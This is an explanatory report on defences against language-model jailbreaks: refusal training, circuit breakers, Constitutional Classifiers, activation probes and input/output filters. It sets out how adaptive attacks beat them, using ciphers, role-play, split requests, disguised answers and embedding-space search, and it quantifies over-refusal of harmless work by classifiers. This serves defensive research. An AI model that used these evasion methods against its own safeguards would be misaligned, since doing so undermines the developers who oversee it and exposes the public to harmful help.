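After training that imitated a prefilling attack, prefilling the model's response with 40 tokens succeeded on 4.5% of requests, down from 57.0%. The training helped less against a search for adversarial strings, whose success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the training's effect.

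*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that running preference training in stages has an effect deeper into the reply. By the paper's measure, total suppression of unsafe replies was about three times as high as after standard DPO. For tokens 20 to 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The model also resisted prefilling better.

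### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues used the refusal direction for adversarial training, which is training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Searching for a new attack at every training step is slow, so they simulated one by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations while training it to refuse harmful requests. The model therefore had to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. Because training changes the direction, they recalculated it every four steps.

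The table shows the share of requests on which attacks succeed before and after this training. In the last column, the attacker removes the direction directly.

| Model | Search for adversarial strings | Rewriting by another model | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% |

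More refusal training on the same requests, without removing the direction, barely changed Llama's score against adversarial strings, which was 28.3% afterwards. The gain therefore came from removing the direction during training, not from the extra examples.

Many of the prompts that still worked on Llama made it switch to another language or to slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from ordinary English instructions, so their defence had the same gap that Wei and colleagues described.

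Coalson and Hong try to give the model several independent ways to refuse. They find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove it, and retrain the model until it refuses again. Then they find the next direction, remove both, and repeat the process. They report an average success rate of 1.6% across six attacks, while the models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts. These are the developers' own results, and circuit breakers looked almost as good when they first appeared.

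### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to interrupt a harmful answer while the model was producing it. They reasoned that attackers can vary their prompts endlessly, but that a model needs certain internal states to write harmful content, so training that disrupts those states should work regardless of the prompt.

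The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations, $a_{\text{old}}$, with those of the model in training, $a_{\text{new}}$. On harmful text, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a_{\text{new}} \cdot a_{\text{old}}}{\|a_{\text{new}}\|\,\|a_{\text{old}}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the new and old states. Training pushes it down until the two are at right angles, and the zero in the formula stops it from going further. On harmless text, a second loss keeps the states where they were:

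$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}\|_2$$

Early in training, nearly all the weight is on the first loss, and by the end the two losses have equal weight. The harmful examples often include only the answer, not the user's request. If the request were included, the model might enter its usual refusing state, and the training would disrupt refusals instead of harmful answers.

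In the first results, the success rate averaged over nine attacks and a test without any attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Prefilling succeeded on 3.3% of requests to the Llama model, down from 84.9%. General ability hardly changed. Zou and colleagues described the method as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output.

Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated one of these tests with a better attack in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The attack searches directly for the numbers that represent a prompt's tokens, much like the search for artificial words that brought erased concepts back in image generators.

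| Version of the attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also generating 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The last row counts a request as broken if any of the replies is harmful. This is easier for the attacker than a single try, though real attackers can try again too. The attack also needs access to the model's weights, and Schwinn and Geisler call it unrealistically strong as a test of closed models. The result shows that the models could still produce the harmful answers. It doesn't show that circuit breakers are worse than ordinary refusal training, because the attack also scored 100% on several models without circuit breakers.

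*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to find prompts that beat circuit breakers, and the attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench. The defence made known attacks less effective, but it failed against attacks adapted to it, contrary to the claim that it would work against any attack.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

Developers' own reports give only a limited view of how well refusals work in commercial models. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 kept refusing malicious coding requests despite its lighter safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's image generation, refusals reduced violations but increased over-refusal. Those tests reused earlier attacks, so they can't measure how well the refusals would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

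OpenAI has changed how it trains its models to respond to risky requests. Deciding whether to refuse outright requires judging the user's intent, which the prompt often doesn't reveal, for example when someone asks how a software flaw works. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training that evaluates the model's answer instead. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and otherwise favours replies that help the user, directly or by pointing to a safe alternative. The model can then explain the flaw in general terms and leave out working instructions.

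OpenAI introduced this training with GPT-5. It reports that GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, that its mistakes were less serious, and that it was considerably more helpful. The models differ in other ways too, but OpenAI says controlled experiments also favoured the new training.

Training that judges the model's answer is closer to what an output filter does. It could also help a patient attacker, who may be able to combine several harmless-looking partial answers into a harmful one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the model still refuses but explains why and suggests alternatives.

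Partial answers make refusals harder to measure. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", but a safe partial answer may not contain one. Testers have to judge whether the information in the reply would help someone do harm.

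## How well do trained classifiers around a language model hold?

Trained classifiers can block most jailbreaks in the narrow field their training covers. Skilled people still get past the best ones, but usually after tens of hours of work.

The best documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An attacker also has to defeat Claude's refusal training.

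### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed categories include explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories, the classifiers would block too many harmless questions.

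A helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, then writes requests in every category and answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a language model invent new attacks, and they add harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate fresh training data without collecting examples by hand.

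Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on this data as an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and another as an output classifier, which reads only Claude's answer. Because the output classifier never sees the prompt, the input classifier also learns to block prompts that try to set up a private code for the answer.

### Scoring an answer as it streams

Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so a filter that waited for the end would act too late. The output classifier therefore gives a new score after every token. The score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, judging from the $k$ tokens written so far:

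$$p_k = \max_{j \le k}\, \sigma(z_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the classifier's raw score at token $j$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The system stops the answer if $p_k$ passes a threshold. The formula keeps the highest score so far because the system can't undo a stop. With a threshold of 0.6 and scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the answer ends at the second token regardless of the third token's low score.

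Training on the maximum token score from the start was unstable because only the highest-scoring token in each example affected the classifier's weights. So Sharma and colleagues began by training on each token's score and gradually moved to the maximum.

### Paid attackers and automated attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, the bug bounty company, to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why they write of "over 3,000 hours".

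A language model graded the answers against checklists drawn from a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average score. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had passing answers to more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report had more than five that passed.

Many of the best reports relied on rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or on very long answers that scored points because of their length. Some of the passing answers may therefore have been of little use to someone making a weapon.

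The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which makes the result much less impressive. A filter that refuses this often is bound to stop many attacks, and a chatbot that used it would not be commercially viable.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. They tested it with automated attacks instead of paid attackers. The classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

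The automated test included techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data and some that they had designed to beat classifiers. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so none could be revised after being blocked.

### The public challenge

Anthropic ran a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 in which people could adapt their attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two.

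One of the four, a team of two, found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another's jailbreak a borderline case, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and adjust the method for some other questions. Anthropic didn't count the remaining two as universal. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing telltale words with innocent ones.

Anthropic points out that its automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have updated them after an attack. Both points are fair, but a determined attacker would also have more than a week.

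Anthropic continued to pay for attacks on later versions and in May 2025 opened a new invitation-only bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. The original design, with its separate input and output classifiers, did worse in further testing than in the public challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The attackers estimated that finding one took 27 hours on average. Anthropic's summary of the first version mentions only one universal jailbreak.

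### Reading the question and the answer together

Many of the attacks on the original design exploited the separation between its two classifiers. Some attackers broke a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for Claude to reassemble, so the input classifier had nothing obvious to catch. Others had Claude answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier had no access to.

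These attacks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Attackers will prefer the method that does less damage, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that people could find better ones.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as Claude writes it. Anthropic's existing input classifier could do this without special training. But it is larger than the old output classifier and now had to read answers as well as prompts, so the safeguard used 50% more compute.

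To reduce compute, Anthropic built a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which blocks them or lets them through. A false alarm at the first stage only adds some computing, so the first classifier can be both small and oversensitive. It passed on about 10% of traffic. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the first stage uses 0.33 units and the second averages $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe on Claude's own activations, which uses even less compute.

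The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Answered all questions | Relative cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
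| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly uses less compute than the exchange classifier, about one-fortieth as much, but its gain in robustness is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.019 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand attempts for the original design and 0.005 for the final one. If the two designs were equally strong and every attempt had the same small chance of success, luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the final design about 15% of the time. The same calculation comparing the final design with the exchange classifier gives about 25%.

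Anthropic also changed the guarded model, some of the questions and the rewards between campaigns, so these counts are only modest evidence that an exchange classifier is harder to evade. It should be harder to evade, since it checks the prompt and answer together and the attacks relied on the link between them.

### Probes on the model's activations

Research on refusal has found that a model's activations can mark a reply as harmful even while the model goes on writing it. A linear probe reads such signals directly. At each token $t$, it takes the activations from all the model's layers as one long list of numbers, $\psi_t$, and computes

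$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $W$ holds one learned weight for each number in the list and $b$ is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of harm.

Running a probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemma 3, where a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

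A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the probe averages its raw scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \left( W^\top \psi_{t-k} + b \right)$$

Training has a second difficulty. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If the probe had to match the label at every token, training would penalise it for correctly treating the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

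$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t / \tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s / \tau}}$$

with $\tau = 1$. Take a harmful exchange with averaged scores of −4, −4 and 4 at three points. (These numbers are invented.) The last point gets 99.9% of the weight, and the total error is about 0.02. With equal weights it would be about 2.7, nearly all of it from the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm. That is appropriate, because in use a single alarm can end the answer.

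The probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked much better than either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the result look a little better than it should, though equal weights did nearly as well. Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final answer. We can't test that claim with the old exchanges, since the people who wrote them were presumably not trying to fool a probe. The later red-teaming of the complete system is a better test.

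In the complete system, the probe reads every exchange. When its score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, alongside normal operation. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

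Cunningham and colleagues report that the original design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final design's 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop by comparing it with the first version's 0.38%, which came from a small sample and a different set of rules. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is 50 refusals per 100,000 queries. If one query in 100,000 (an invented figure) were a real attempt to build a weapon and the system caught it, the other 49 refusals would be false alarms. Most of these would probably affect people who work in biology or chemistry, so a low average rate can still mean a lot of trouble for a few users.

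### What "no universal jailbreak" means

The main claim for the final system, based on an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, is that no attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The detailed results support a slightly stronger claim, that no attack got it to answer all eight with even half that detail.

After 30 hours of work, one attack passed on six or seven of the eight questions at the half-detail standard. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on "a majority of target queries", so the attack qualifies as one at that standard. They can report finding none only because their test required an attack to pass on all eight questions.

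Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, had raised a similar objection to the first bounty. He thought even a jailbreak for some of the questions would show a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues set the high bar because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs correct help with nearly all of them. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, whereas an unguarded language model would help with every step.

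This is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks. But real steps are not independent, because a method that works on one question often works on the next. An attacker can also try several jailbreaks, or look up a missing step elsewhere. The independence model is more useful for illustrating why partial protection has value than for estimating the risk.

One abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* makes the same claim for the cascade without the probe, that no attack got it to answer all eight questions in comparable detail, based on more than 560,000 queries. A footnote in the full paper reports that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore produce a clean result and still miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers could find.

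Anthropic organised the tests of its own product. It chose the questions, set prizes of up to $35,000, and used language models to grade the answers. The paper thanks the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but does not report their results separately.

The classifiers also protect only a small field. The tests covered only CBRN questions, so the results don't show how well the classifiers hold against requests for malware or copied novels. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

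Even a good classifier depends on the software around it. During the first bounty, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier raised an alarm. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, though the same error in the real product would also have let users read the harmful text.

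### Tests by outsiders

UK AISI, a government body, has attacked several companies' systems. Davies, who works there, reports that his team broke every system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported automated universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Developing them took months of research and hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The paper does not specify which generation of Constitutional Classifiers it tested.

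An ordinary account that was flagged so many times would probably lose access. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, which a classifier that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect. Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

The next dispute was about cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are much harder to tell apart. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its release, and none found a universal jailbreak.

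On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to the model, and Anthropic disabled it for everyone. Anthropic understood the reason to be a single narrow bypass. It said the bypass had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details, so this account comes only from Anthropic.

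*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the model was available again by 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure resistance to new ones. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic warned that the new classifier raises the risk of false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

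The episode shows the main practical advantage of a separate classifier: a company can replace it within weeks without changing the underlying model. Anthropic expects to need this, because it suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance and thinks it likely that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first detects whether the content concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic.

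An attacker has to hide the subject of a request to get past a topic classifier, and a plausible excuse for asking won't help. But the classifier also sends harmless biology homework to the second stage, which takes more compute. Anthropic's first stage can let homework through without that second check, but it may also miss an attack that looks like homework.

Anthropic also withholds some details of its classifiers for security reasons, but it has published the training method, the red-teaming counts and the failures. OpenAI reports the share of hostile test prompts that lead its image generator to produce an image that violates its policies, while Anthropic reports how many serious jailbreaks people found per thousand attempts. OpenAI's rate depends on which prompts it saved, and Anthropic's depends on how skilled and persistent its attackers were, so the two rates can't be used to tell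 which company's filters are stronger.

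## Which holds up better against the same attacks, filters or refusal training?

A good filter usually stops more known attacks than refusal training does, but it loses much of that advantage when attackers design their prompts to evade it.

### Known attacks on seven models

Xin and colleagues tested ten published jailbreaks on seven language models, though not every attack on every model. Five were small open models and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All seven date from 2024 or earlier. They recorded how often each attack succeeded against the model alone, and whether six filters would have caught the prompt or the answer. They used 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic to measure false alarms. GPT-4 judged the answers.

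Three of the filters, LlamaGuard, PromptGuard and InjecGuard, are trained classifiers. Another is OpenAI's moderation service. GradSafe examines how training a model to comply with the prompt would change its weights. The last filter is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers asked to judge the text.

Their main measure is the pass rate, the share of prompts for which a filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer. It includes prompts that the model refused, since a refusal contains nothing for an output filter to flag, so it isn't comparable with an attack's success rate on the model alone. For Mistral-7B, they also counted the successful prompts that each input filter missed. The table uses those counts to show the share of requests for which an attack got a harmful answer, with Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

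| Attack | Llama 3.1 alone | Mistral alone | Mistral with OpenAI moderation | Mistral with LlamaGuard | Mistral with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 31% | 98% | 28% | 12% | 1% |
| Request split into parts | 9% | 67% | 38% | 15% | 0% |
| Prompt tuned to the model | 38% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request reworded inside another scenario | 56% | 85% | 53% | 10% | 2% |

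Without a filter, Mistral refused very little and Llama refused much more. With LlamaGuard checking its prompts, Mistral gave fewer harmful answers than unfiltered Llama under three of the four attacks, and with o3 checking them, under all four. The comparison is rough because some attacks produce different prompts for each model, and the two models differ in ability as well as training.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. PromptGuard's results are weak support for this, since it also flagged every harmless request. The o3 filter is better evidence because it let through at most 9% of the prompts for any attack on any model. The next table shows how the filters handled requests without a jailbreak.

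| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

Some entries in the study's detailed results contradict each other. One row lists PromptGuard as flagging every prompt but still letting 57% through. Small differences between filters are therefore unreliable, but the gap between filtered and unfiltered Mistral is too large for such errors to explain.

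Filters sometimes caught attacks much more easily by checking the model's answer than by checking the prompt. When one attack disguised requests to GPT-4o as coding tasks, LlamaGuard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 10% of the prompts and 59% of the answers.

### Attacks designed for the filter

Most of these attacks were designed to beat a model without a filter. Xin and colleagues therefore changed the repeated rewriting attack to keep trying until the model's answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate against filtered Mistral rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter.

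They read this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking take more effort, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter prevented the original attack from succeeding on about 69 of every 100 requests, but the adapted attack on only about 9. The test covered a single attack on one small model, and the filter was far from the best of the six.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found a similar gap with a stronger system. They put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model. Both filters were Google's Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, prompted with instructions and a few examples. They tested the system on a set of requests with no plausible innocent use. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively succeeded on none of them, with 40 tries at each. An attack built for this system succeeded on 71%, and another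 version, developed mostly on a substitute system, succeeded on 33%.

The researchers had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses, so the conditions favoured the defence. The filters still gave some protection, since the 71% success rate was lower than the existing attack's rate against the unfiltered model. But the 0% score was almost no guide to how the system would do against someone who had studied it.

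McKenzie and colleagues recommend making a filter's refusals look the same as the model's own, because an attacker who knows which part of the system blocked a request can focus on defeating that part. This conflicts with telling users why their requests are blocked. Anthropic's API, for example, gives developers a reason and a category when a request to Claude Fable 5 is blocked.

Anthropic initially hid the Fable safeguards meant to keep the model from helping to develop competing AI models. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It said hiding them was the wrong trade-off, apologised and made them visible.

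### How much a second layer adds

For a harmful answer to reach the user, the model has to yield and the filter has to miss it:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model yields}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model yields})$$

The last factor is the filter's miss rate on the attacks that get past refusal training, which may differ from its miss rate on attacks in general. Suppose attackers send 1,000 prompts, the model complies with 100 of them, and the filter misses 50 of the 1,000. If the misses are spread evenly, the filter misses 5 of the 100 successful attacks, and 0.5% of all attacks get through.

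Now suppose that the same prompts tend to defeat both layers, so that 40 of the filter's 50 misses are among those 100. The filter then misses 40% of the attacks that beat the model, and 4% of all attacks get through. That is eight times as many, although the model still yields to 10% of attacks and the filter still misses 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

In practice, a filter and a model can also fail on the same prompts less often than chance would predict. When the attack on Mistral split requests into parts, LlamaGuard missed 22% of the prompts that beat the model and 58% of those that didn't. A likely reason is that some prompts garbled the request so badly that neither the filter nor the model could recognise it.

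An attacker who adapts increases the overlap between the layers' failures by looking for prompts that defeat both. In the test with OpenAI's moderation service, the filter missed about 29% of the original attack's successes and about 90% of the adapted attack's. Multiplying a model's failure rate by a filter's miss rate, both measured on old attacks, can therefore make a layered system look much safer than it is.

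### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how a current system splits protection between the two methods. Like the later 5.1 versions, the two products have the same weights, but Mythos lifts some of Fable's classifiers for vetted users. Those classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier stops a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

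In one test, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks on a version of the browser without its full defences. Mythos, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic didn't publish a score for Fable because its classifiers flag such tasks so consistently that users in effect get Opus 4.8. In another test, on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs.

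Fable's safeguards block most users from an ability that the weights still contain, and Anthropic can give a chosen customer access to it without further training. Anthropic planned to offer some biologists a version with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity ones on. Refusal training is much less flexible because it affects everyone who uses the same weights.

Mythos and Fable behave almost identically on subjects the classifiers don't cover. Anthropic gave both harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, without its standing instructions. Mythos responded harmlessly to 97.09% and Fable to 96.94%, so refusal training accounted for nearly all the harmless responses on those subjects.

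In cybersecurity, the classifiers made a large difference. Anthropic had an automated attacker attempt a set of short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns for each, restarting or going back a step whenever the model blocked it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which both had lighter cybersecurity safeguards, and 5% with Fable. The models also differ in their training, but Fable is the most capable of the three, so lack of ability can't explain its low figure.

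Outside testers also found that Fable resisted old attacks better than new ones. One partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none. UK AISI's testers built a new jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an automated attack, but could not reliably get a complete one. UK AISI warns that these times don't measure the safeguards' relative strength, because the testing window was short and the testers had to adapt their methods.

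A public bounty received about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards. No universal jailbreak was found, but two jailbreaks worked on a single, simpler task. Participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, so they had fewer options than Anthropic's own automated attacker.

### The cost of over-refusal

Trained refusals in recent models rarely stop harmless requests. Anthropic found that Mythos refused 0.03% of sensitive but acceptable prompts from the same 16 policy areas. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported only that Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and some interventions were correct. But Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would stop many harmless requests, and at first sent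 most biology and chemistry questions to the older model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology interventions by about 85% in the company's own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that, with the September release, some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions, which suggests that over-refusal can lose a developer customers.

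Some of these false alarms come from a safety margin that makes the filters more robust. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those requests. It argues that this happened with the bypass that led to Fable's suspension in June 2026. In that bypass, Amazon researchers got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Without the margin, a filter would block fewer harmless requests, but even a minor bypass might produce something harmful.

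Filters also flag harmless requests because of their topic. In Xin and colleagues' test, these included a tutorial on the history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. Models can also refuse harmless requests if their instructions are too cautious. When Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses on its website, Fable responded harmlessly to 98.51% of harmful requests, up from 96.94%, but it also refused 0.49% of acceptable requests, up from 0.01%.

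False alarms accumulate as a developer adds layers of defense. If two layers each independently block 5% of harmless requests, together they block $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. In OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, adding the chat model's refusals more than doubled over-refusal.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on how someone accesses the model. A Fable user who trips a classifier in one of Anthropic's apps gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Developers using the API get no answer unless they have set up another model to take over.

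### Computing cost and speed of repair

A filter has to run on every request, whereas refusal training adds little computation once it is finished, unless the model reasons at length about its policy before answering. Filtering can still be fast and add little computation. LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds per conversation in Xin and colleagues' test, and Anthropic's cascade with a probe adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4. Using o3 as a filter cost $0.0096 per conversation, or $9,600 per million, and added about seven seconds, which is too slow for most chatbots.

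Filters are quicker to repair. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the US government's order about the Amazon bypass.

Anthropic handled a fault in Mythos's trained behaviour differently. Reviewers found that the model gave people who were going to take illegal drugs anyway too much specific guidance, such as on doses and combinations. Before the launch, Anthropic changed Fable's standing instructions on its website, which improved the results there, and left correcting the model's training to future releases.

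Retraining can stop an attack, but users may have to wait for the next model. The attack that tunes its prompt to the model succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo but on none to the later GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to resist it, though Xin and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

### Judging a request in context

Some requests are harmful only as part of a series. A well-trained model can use the earlier conversation to recognize them. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. Mythos declined the later requests because of what the user had put together through the earlier ones. It also took earlier turns into account when a user asked to start afresh.

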